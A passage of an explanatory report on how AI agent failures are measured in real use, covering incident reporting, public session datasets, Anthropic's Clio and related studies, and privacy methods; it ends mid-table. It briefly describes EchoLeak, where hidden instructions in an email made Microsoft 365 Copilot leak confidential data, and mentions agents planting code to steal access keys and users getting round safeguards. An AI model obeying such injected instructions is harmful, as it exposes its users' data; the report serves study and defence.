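All three causes could contribute to the same incident, but each needs a different fix. The travel company can change its retry rule, and the airline can make its tool recognise a repeated request. Someone who reads only a public report that an "AI agent booked two seats" can't tell which of these fixes would help.

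Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as an example of the problem. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. An analyst can tell from public information that the surrounding software blocked neither the instructions nor the leak, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as suspicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, the analyst would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning would still be imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

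Because these records are sensitive, the framework separates what should go into an incident report from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, and a description of the tools. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and anonymised session identifiers. It would also keep records of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. For serious incidents, investigators might need secure access to the same model version to try to reproduce the failure.

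Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep full logs for an initial period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and retain logs longer for higher-risk work, such as agents that help with financial decisions or use a customer's accounts to make purchases. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible under zero retention, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Such rules can screen out malicious customers, but they would do little to prevent accidental failures, such as an honest travel company's agent booking two seats.

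The framework also depends on cooperation that mostly doesn't exist. Although the EU's AI Act obliges some developers to report serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues found no secure, dedicated system for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. Companies unsure of their liability may prefer not to document a failure, and a regulator that receives the logs may lack the expertise to analyse them. The researchers also haven't shown that the three categories work in practice, since their worked example relies on public information and does not answer the main question.

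### Donated chats and published coding sessions

The best-known public substitute for a provider's logs is WildChat, a collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT and asked users for explicit consent to publish their conversations without identifying details. People who wanted to discuss confidential work had good reason to use another service. Most of the conversations are also short. Sheahan and Carroll found that about 67% of a random sample of about 100,000 had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat gives useful estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary conversation, but much poorer estimates of how often agents fail.

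Most public agent traces come from programmers, who often publish their work on GitHub. SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who installed Entire, a program that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the resulting code. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects that use Entire and download the logs if the project's licence allows redistribution. The collection contains no private company code. About 16% of the sessions come from the project of the company that makes Entire, and about 69% used Claude Code. A session may also be missing if the developer abandoned all of its output, because Entire publishes a log only when the developer saves some code.

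The composition of such a collection can change quickly. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Agents may have improved, but the developers, projects and tools in the collection also changed, so these figures alone don't show whether better agents caused the rise.

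*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* combined SWE-chat with public sessions from SpecStory, another recording program, which saves chat histories as text files in a project's folder. The team searched GitHub for these files in April 2026 and found 14,789 sessions in 1,441 projects, none of which overlapped with their copy of SWE-chat. The SpecStory sessions add more developers, but again only those who installed a recording program and whose files ended up in public.

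Removing the text of a session can make it safer to publish, but it also hides most failures. *TraceLab* (2026) released records of 4,265 conversations between 43 developers and their coding agents. It removed the users' messages and the text of each tool's inputs and outputs, keeping only their lengths, along with timings and other measures of computing use. An engineer can use the dataset to plan server capacity, but can't tell from it whether an agent did what the user asked.

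Researchers can also study the code that agents submit. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests that agents opened on public GitHub projects, together with reviews and comments. These records show what reviewers objected to and whether they accepted the code. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) points out that a pull request doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran or how it reacted to failed tests. A run that crashed before submitting anything leaves no pull request.

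### The largest public collection of agent sessions

*AgentLogs* covers 635,886 agent sessions from 40,565 public projects between 11 May 2025 and 29 September 2026. The sessions ran on GitHub's servers. A developer assigns a task, and the agent works in a fresh, isolated environment until it opens or updates a pull request. Anyone can read the session logs for public projects on GitHub. Richards and colleagues downloaded these logs, which include the prompts, the model's reasoning text and 28.5 million tool calls with their results.

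The researchers did not ask the developers for consent, arguing that GitHub's policies permit the collection of public data. To limit personal information, they kept only the name, number and creation date of each user's account, though prompts and comments may contain more. Collecting data without consent has a scientific advantage because the dataset doesn't depend on who volunteers. The dataset also includes sessions that ended in an error or whose code nobody accepted, which makes it a much better source for failure rates than one that leaves out abandoned work.

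The dataset still represents a narrow part of agent use. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs for which the team could identify the agent, although the underlying model was often Claude. The dataset excludes private projects, sessions on developers' own computers, and projects with fewer than ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Only 2.18% of projects with ten or more stars had used the platform. The dataset also omits projects that their owners had deleted or made private by September 2026, so it would miss a serious accident if the owner hid the project afterward.

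From 24 November to 8 December 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 recorded sessions were requests for code review, a type that is otherwise rare in the data. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions. If an analyst divided failures by all sessions, the failure rate might change in those two weeks even if the agents behaved as before. Judging by the published totals, about 2% of sessions appear to have no log, and an analyst would need to check whether those sessions failed more often than the rest.

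The dataset also doesn't label each session as a success or a failure. A developer may reject good code because plans have changed, or accept code with a hidden fault. Researchers have to define failure and apply the definition to the logs themselves, but outsiders can check their work. Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million coding-agent conversations, about 37 times the number of tasks in *AgentLogs*, but published only aggregate results, so outsiders can't check that analysis.

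### Surveys of teams that run agents

Public coding sessions provide little information about agents in banks, hospitals or sales departments. Pan and colleagues tried to learn about these agents from the people who build them. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 responses to an online survey. They restricted their main analysis to the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Among the 69 respondents who named a field, 48% worked in technology, 44% in finance and banking and 42% in corporate services, with some choosing more than one. One interviewed team ran an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers.

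The researchers began with teams in their professional network at large technology companies, then looked for others to broaden the sample. They advertised the survey on social media, in an online course and at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Company policy determined which teams could give interviews, and most of those teams were in the Americas. The researchers wanted to learn how successful deployments work, so their sample probably also under-represents teams that abandoned an agent after it failed.

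Such a survey can reveal problems that never appear in a public log, but it depends on what developers know and are willing to tell. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the developers' main challenge and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions with users. Many teams may therefore have no standard failure rate to report. The survey didn't count failures per task, and it includes users' perspective only through what developers reported. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

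## How providers analyse conversations without reading them

Teams can describe their agents' problems in an interview, but counting failures requires logs, and the companies that hold the logs have promised their users privacy. In December 2024 Anthropic published *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to get counts without letting analysts read what users wrote. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only the groups and their sizes. Anthropic now calls the system, originally named Clio ("Claude insights and observations"), Anthropic Insights. Anthropic also built it because users send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could read, and because some of them would distress the people reading.

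### One session through the pipeline

Suppose a traveller asks Claude, in the Claude.ai app, to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris on 14 March so she can be with her brother during his operation at a hospital she names. As in the earlier double booking, the confirmation tool times out, Claude tries again, and she ends up with two seats. This invented session illustrates the steps that Tamkin and colleagues describe.

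Clio starts from a random sample. The published analyses cover consumer accounts and exclude business customers, including those who connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface). If a travel company had built the agent, these analyses could not have included the session.

Clio can draw its sample in two ways. It can pick whole conversations, which gives long and short ones the same chance, and read each up to its latest turn. Or it can pick individual model outputs, keep the latest one picked from each conversation, and read the transcript up to that point. The second method makes a session with ten outputs roughly ten times as likely to enter the sample as a session with one, but the transcript may end too early to show a failure. Suppose the traveller's session has ten outputs and the seventh is the call that times out. If Clio picks one of the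 ten at random, there is a 70% chance that the transcript ends before the error message arrives.

Next, Clio extracts attributes of the conversation, called facets. Software computes simple ones, such as the number of turns, and Claude answers questions about the rest. In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered open questions in at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. Asked what task the user wanted done, it might write: "The task is to book the cheapest flight between two cities." This answer leaves out the hospital and the brother, and also the timeout, because nobody asked about it.

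An analyst who wants to study failures has to add a question, such as "Did a tool fail, and what did the assistant do next?" The answer might be "A booking tool timed out, and the assistant repeated the request successfully." That is a fair summary of the transcript, which contains no sign of the double booking. One of the fundamental limits Tamkin and colleagues list is that Clio analyses what happens in conversations, not what happens in the world as a result.

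Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into k clusters. It places k centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps. For large datasets, k can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

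The question determines which sessions are grouped together. Grouping by task puts the traveller's session with other flight bookings, whether or not anything went wrong in them, while grouping by tool failure puts it with other timeouts, many of them probably from programming. Clio can also break down the clusters from one question by the answers to another, so an analyst could see what share of flight bookings involved a failed tool, which is the P(c) that a laboratory test cannot supply.

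A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words for each cluster. It worked from 50 random summaries in the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. The outside summaries helped it choose a name that distinguished the cluster from its neighbours, such as "Search for and book airline tickets" rather than "Help with travel".

Clio also removes clusters that might identify someone. Each cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on how this kind of output can still leak private details, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. Another model scores each cluster's description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio deletes clusters with private information. A cluster about flight bookings would easily pass both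 checks, but one about double bookings might be too small.

There can be thousands of remaining clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude reads groups of about 40 related clusters, proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent category and renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each level. In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the target for the middle level is 100. The traveller's session would end up in "Search for and book airline tickets", perhaps under "Plan and arrange travel" and then "Help with everyday tasks". The analyst sees the names, descriptions and counts for these clusters. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

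Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the aggregation minimums or the final audit, and a small number of authorised people can trace results to accounts. When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, the staff used Clio on a large sample of its sessions to look for unforeseen risks. The company can therefore investigate agent sessions that would never appear in its published figures.

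Microsoft researchers used a simpler procedure for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Bing Copilot conversations. Automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and language models labelled the conversations. The researchers analysed files that contained only the labels and other measurements, and they reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users.

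### How accurate the groups are

Tamkin and colleagues checked the steps separately and then tested the pipeline as a whole.

| What they checked | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | People compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries | 96% accurate |
| Scores for how concerning a conversation is | People and Claude scored the same 200 conversations from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
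| Clusters | People reviewed 5,904 assignments to 183 clusters | 97% of titles accurate; about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong |
| Hierarchy | People reviewed 1,094 assignments to higher-level clusters | 97% of titles accurate |
| Whole pipeline, ordinary topics | Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic conversations from 20 known categories | 94% in the right category |
| Whole pipeline, harmful topics | Clio sorted 19,488 synthetic conversations from 18 known categories | 84% in the right category |
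| Privacy | A model looked for private information in a sample of 5,000 conversations | Found in about 10% of conversations, 1.5% of summaries and no cluster descriptions |

The 96% accuracy figure for summaries averages two groups. Half of the 200 conversations were a random sample of traffic, and safety software had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. Summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The 93% is the better guide to ordinary use, but it is based on only 100 conversations, so the true rate could be between about 86% and 97%. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Agent sessions are often long, so a two-sentence summary may leave out more requests.

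In the tests of the whole pipeline, Claude wrote synthetic conversations to fit categories that the researchers had chosen, and Clio then had to assign its clusters to those same categories. This made the tests easier than real use in one respect, since real conversations aren't written to fit preset categories. Still, accuracy stayed above 92% in all 15 languages, compared with about 5% for random guessing, so Clio is good at recognising what a conversation is about.

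Whether it can recognise that an agent has failed is less clear, because the published accuracy figures for clusters come from questions about topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) warned researchers not to cite those figures in support of clusters that judge the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, because the 2024 paper had not validated such questions. The closest that paper comes to testing judgement is the 0.84 correlation between Claude's and human reviewers' concern scores. The two ranked conversations in a similar order, but they might still disagree on how many were failures.

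### Agents seen one tool call at a time

Anthropic applied the method to agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the public API, where thousands of customers run agents they designed themselves. It also uses samples of 500,000 sessions, 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 user interruptions from Claude Code.

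The company analysed individual tool calls because it cannot reliably link API requests into sessions. For each sampled call, Claude read the instructions and the conversation up to that point. It then judged what the agent was doing, how risky the action was, whether any safeguard applied and whether a person was involved.

Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

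These figures are relevant to what happens after a failure, but none of them is a failure rate. A person may catch a mistake before it does harm, and a reversible mistake may do little harm. The 0.8% is the share of calls that are irreversible, and the share of tasks with at least one such call may be higher. If irreversible calls were spread evenly and independently, about 7.7% of tasks with ten calls would contain at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agent, such as those that send messages or make payments, so many tasks would contain none and some would contain several.

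The figures for human involvement are too high. Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript may include text by a person who isn't steering the agent, such as a user's message that the agent has to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, so the 27% of calls with no apparent human involvement is close to a minimum. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

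Claude Code provides whole sessions, which show when users interrupt the agent, a possible sign of failure. In the sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. So at least 19% of interruptions had a reason other than a mistake by the agent, and even the 32% includes cases where the user had forgotten to mention something.

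Interruptions also depend on how people supervise, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Users who review each action can stop a bad one by refusing approval, but those who have switched approvals off have to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

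Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Here too, Claude judged which tasks were hardest and which had succeeded.

Anthropic lists several limits to its study. It covers one provider's models over a few months. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API calls and no other field for more than a few percent, so the study provides little evidence about booking agents. Customers may have people review an agent's work later, which Anthropic cannot observe. Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Claude produced the labels, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they could validate the labels only on internal data, which may not resemble what customers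 do.

Tests mixed into the traffic make it harder to compare laboratory and field results. If a developer tests an agent through the public API, the test calls look much like real ones, so a dataset meant to check laboratory results ends up containing some tests. In the cluster with the highest average risk that Anthropic lists, 6.0 out of 10, agents plant hidden code to steal access keys. The company believes that many such cases are security evaluations. It also can't tell whether the financial trades that some agents order ever take place.

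### Judging whether a coding session succeeded

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), comes closer to measuring a failure rate. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers could not ask users whether they got what they wanted, so they relied on graders that read the transcripts.

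One grader judged whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. Another looked for evidence of success, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the task, or a user saying the result was right. A third looked for evidence of trouble, including errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints. A session counted as a verified success if the first grader judged it successful and there was at least one piece of hard evidence. The researchers left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

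The success rate depends heavily on how success is measured. Among users whom Claude rated as having intermediate or better knowledge of the task, 28–33% of sessions were verified successes, but 91–92% were at least partial successes. The graders therefore judged only 8–9% to be outright failures, while roughly 70% either fell short of full success or had no hard evidence of it. Many of that 70% probably went well, because a user who gets a useful answer may close the program without confirming that it worked. For novices, 15% of sessions were verified successes and 77% were at least partial successes. These rates are adjusted for differences in the kind and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

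Hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, does not prove that an agent did the task correctly. The agent that Yang, He and colleagues describe had passed its tests before it uploaded the work to the wrong place. The evidence also depends on what users say. In sessions that produced code, managers had slightly higher verified success than software engineers, but Anthropic suggests that managers may just be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

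The link between expertise and success has a similar weakness. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by checking whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A session that goes badly may make the user look less expert. If so, part of the difference in success between novices and other users comes from how expertise was measured.

The researchers also compared some labels with telemetry, the technical data that Claude Code records automatically. Telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a grader labelled as creating or modifying code. This confirms that the grader can identify the kind of work done, which is easier than assessing its quality. According to Anthropic, the graders' labels also matched those of a stronger reference model in most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake. Human labels might not resolve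 this either, because many sessions are too long and complex for people to judge reliably.

This data is better than SWE-chat in one respect, because it includes sessions in which users gave up without saving any code. Anthropic found that 19% of novices' troubled sessions failed and produced no code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Collections like SWE-chat would tend to miss these sessions, and so miss a disproportionate share of inexperienced users' failures.

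The study excludes non-interactive use, in which a program or schedule starts the agent and nobody watches it work. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity and plans to develop a way to measure it. Failures in such use are probably harder to notice, because no user is there to object and the graders would have no complaints or thanks to use as evidence.

The mix of tasks also changed quickly. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Tests weighted by the October mix would have been out of date by April.

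### Questions from outside researchers

In all these studies the provider chose the questions and decided what to publish. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes an objection from Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic has partly addressed this with a pilot, described in its *Enabling independent research*, in which three outside groups (a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR) designed their own studies. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from Claude Code and the others from Claude.ai.

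The groups could ask nearly anything that Claude can answer by reading a conversation. Anthropic's examples include whether the assistant pushes back on the user and how many times Claude corrects itself. Open questions produced clusters, while multiple-choice and numerical questions produced counts. The groups could also request measurements that need no model, such as the number of messages. They could not run the system themselves, see a conversation or study business customers. The Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

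Anthropic's staff helped word the questions, its legal and privacy teams reviewed them, and staff then read every cluster before releasing it. The contracts limited the company's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, confidential business information and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. Anthropic redacted or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.33% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's. These clusters covered about 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The company told the researchers the reason each time, and later published the same results they had received.

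The redactions are small but not random. Anthropic shared most clusters that described misuse and withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. It had good reason to keep these methods private, but getting around a safeguard is also a failure of the system. The released data is therefore least informative about one of the failures that researchers try hardest to provoke in laboratory tests.

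Badly worded questions caused more trouble. Researchers inside Anthropic refine their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made this impractical for outsiders. The outsiders practised on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper, says the researchers revised their questions until Claude's answers were 100% accurate on the conversations they checked. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude.ai, and some of the pilot's questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

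Questions about failure are especially likely to bias the results. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will find something wrong in all of them. The instructions for naming clusters make this worse by slightly favouring names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. In Anthropic's examples, Claude's agreement with a user is described as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without hedging is labelled "overconfidence". Anthropic advises researchers to offer a "nothing notable" option, or to have a separate classifier select the problem conversations before grouping them.

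Cluster sizes are also poor measures of frequency for other reasons. Small differences in Claude's wording can split one kind of failure across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate how common something is, then open clusters to find out what each category contains.

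Even a well-defined category can be too rare to measure precisely. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the system on 250,000 conversations from one week. It found requests for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002%. That is at most about 25 and 5 conversations in the sample. With a count of five, the true rate could be as low as a third of the measured rate or more than twice as high. An agent failure that occurs once in 50,000 sessions would be just as hard to measure with a sample of this size.

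METR tested one of Claude's judgements without reading the private sessions. Its study relies on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI, so METR had Claude make similar estimates for tasks from an earlier study of developers, where the actual times were known. Anthropic reports that the estimates correlated with those times. The same approach could test a grader for agent failures, but only if somebody had already established which test sessions failed.

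## What privacy protection hides and what still leaks

A failure that occurs once in 50,000 sessions is hard to measure even in complete data, and privacy rules often stop providers from reporting such small counts. The rules can also keep a company's own engineers from reading the sessions they need. Even so, removing identifiers and grouping conversations do not always hide personal details.

### Why rare failures disappear first

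An aggregation minimum is the smallest number of users or records a group must contain before a provider reports it. Suppose the minimum is 1,000 users and the provider analyses a sample of one million users. A failure that occurs for 1 user in 10,000 would affect about 100 people in the sample. It would be missing from the results even if the software recognised every case and put them all in one group. The provider would need a sample of about ten million users to report it.

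Now suppose that one common failure affects 1% of the million users and 50 rare ones each affect 1 in 10,000. If no user experiences more than one, 15,000 users are affected, and the published results cover the 10,000 who experienced the common failure. An analyst would see two-thirds of the affected users but only one of the 51 kinds of failure. A tester who had produced any of the other 50 in a laboratory would not find it in the field data, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't happen in real use.

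The minimums that companies have published are below 1,000. Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot used a minimum of 200 users, and *Understanding Documentation Use Through Log Analysis* (2023), a Google study of four cloud services, plotted only clusters with over 500 users. Anthropic's Economic Index has minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state, according to a copy of its notes on the data platform Baselight, though these may be for statistical reliability as much as for privacy. Anthropic mentions a minimum for Clio's clusters but doesn't give the number.

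Even a low minimum can block the comparison that a laboratory test needs, because Anthropic applies it to combinations of categories as well as to single ones. Suppose that 1% of a sample of 250,000 conversations, the size used in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, are flight bookings. If 2% of those 2,500 bookings meet a timeout and 30% of those fail, as in the earlier example, the sample contains 50 bookings with a timeout, of which 15 failed. With a minimum of 50, Anthropic would release the first number and suppress the second, so nobody outside the company could calculate the failure rate.

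Anthropic merges clusters below the minimum, so a released cluster may combine distinct activities under one name. An analyst can also sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, so the remaining conversation must have high frustration. The analyst can learn how many cases are missing this way, but not what went wrong in them.

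Anthropic plans to "substantially" raise the minimums a cluster must meet to be reported, after privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, raising the minimum from 50 conversations to 500 would mean a failure had to occur in at least 1 in 500 conversations to be reported, rather than 1 in 5,000.

Privacy protection hides much less about common uses. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) repeated an analysis of occupations using Clio's clusters instead of individual conversations and got similar results for many questions. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns that may matter a great deal, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's safety staff can run Clio without minimums, but outsiders can't.

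### Differential privacy

A minimum is a rule of thumb. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes the published result very little. It works by adding random noise. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. Ignoring δ, a very small allowance for exceptions, an ε of 0.1 means that no result is more than about 1.1 times as likely with the traveller's session in the data as without it. At an ε of 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 5 it is 148. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The Google study of cloud services used an ε below 1.1.

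Each further release weakens the guarantee, because the ε values add up. An analyst who wants ten tables under a total ε of 1 has 0.1 for each. At that level, the noise added to a count typically moves it by about 14 in either direction. If 3,000 sessions contain a timeout, an error of 14 is less than half a percent. If three sessions contain a double booking, the analyst can't tell a real problem from an empty category, because the published count will be zero or negative about 39% of the time and 20 or more about 10% of the time.

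Protecting each person rather than each conversation requires even more noise. If one traveller may have ten sessions in the data, hiding all ten takes ten times as much noise as hiding one.

### A private counterpart to Clio

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version of the Clio procedure with this guarantee. The Google team's system summarises conversations and converts the summaries into numbers as Clio does, but the later steps differ:

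1. A noisy clustering algorithm releases only the centres of the clusters, and each conversation goes to the nearest centre.
2. The software adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that then fall below a threshold.
3. In each remaining cluster, a language model reads a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
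4. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model in Urania's last step never receives a conversation, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to leave out names. Clio relies on such an instruction. The drawback of Urania's approach is that an unforeseen failure probably has no keyword. A list of 200 might include "timeout" but almost certainly not "booked twice after a lost reply". Noise can also create false clusters by pushing an empty one past the size threshold, and Urania then gives it random keywords.

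Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in its output. Each total below is the sum of the ε values for clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 90.7% |
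| Very low privacy | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46.1% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27.1% |
| High privacy | 5 | 7.8% |

The strictest setting lost more than 90% of topics, even though it is far looser than the 1.1 in Google's earlier study. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Between the two loosest settings, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation. They couldn't identify which ones from their evaluation, though rare types are the most likely candidates.

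Other measures in the study make the loss look smaller. A language model comparing pairs of summaries chose the private one 62–70% of the time. But this only tests how well a summary describes a given conversation, and when the model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Topic coverage matters more for finding failures. Better clustering might improve coverage, and Liu and colleagues present Urania as a first step. Urania protects each conversation separately, so its guarantee is weaker for a person with many conversations.

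Google has since applied Urania to real prompts in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people use image generation. The method suits broad trends of that kind. Checking a laboratory test is harder because earlier work mostly publishes a separate noisy count for each attribute, as *SHIP* (2026) notes in its comparison of such systems. An analyst would learn roughly how many sessions had a timeout and how many failed, but not how many failed after a timeout.

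### A month of degraded answers

Privacy controls can also slow down the people fixing a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how three bugs in the systems that run Claude intermittently made its answers worse between August and early September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

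The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the software exclude the most probable next word.

Users began complaining in early August. As with the Claude Code complaints of 2026, Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and it didn't start investigating until late August. Engineers deployed the fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. They reversed the last of the other faulty changes on 12 September.

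Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says its privacy controls were also an obstacle because they limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback. Engineers needed the bad conversations to identify or reproduce the bugs.

The first bug affected 0.8% of requests, or about 8,000 in every million, which was common enough to pass any of the published minimums. A count of bad answers might have survived aggregation, but an engineer would still have needed examples to find the cause. If users had rated 0.6% of the affected requests, the share of turns that developers rated in the Google study by Nam and colleagues, engineers would have had about 48 per million requests to read, and nothing would have distinguished them from ordinary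 complaints.

The postmortem doesn't estimate how much of the 30 days was due to privacy controls. Noisy evaluations and overlapping symptoms may have accounted for more of that time. Anthropic kept the controls and promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback.

### What a model can infer from de-identified chats

The usual alternative to aggregation is to remove identifying details and share the rest. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much this hides. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and asked users for their age, gender and country. A language model, Llama 3.3, found personal information in 34.5% of about 1.24 million messages. Most of it was about things like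 jobs, habits and moods. Only 1.5% of the flagged messages were about age and 0.3% about gender.

To de-identify the histories, the researchers had the same model flag every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages entirely. They give conflicting accounts of whether they also removed the names of people and places. In one place they describe this as part of the cleaning, but elsewhere they say they used name-detection software only to measure how much people disclose. This matters because a user's country is much easier to guess if city names remain.

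Llama then predicted each user's traits from what was left. The table shows weighted F1 scores, which combine how often the predictions are right with the share of each group's members the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
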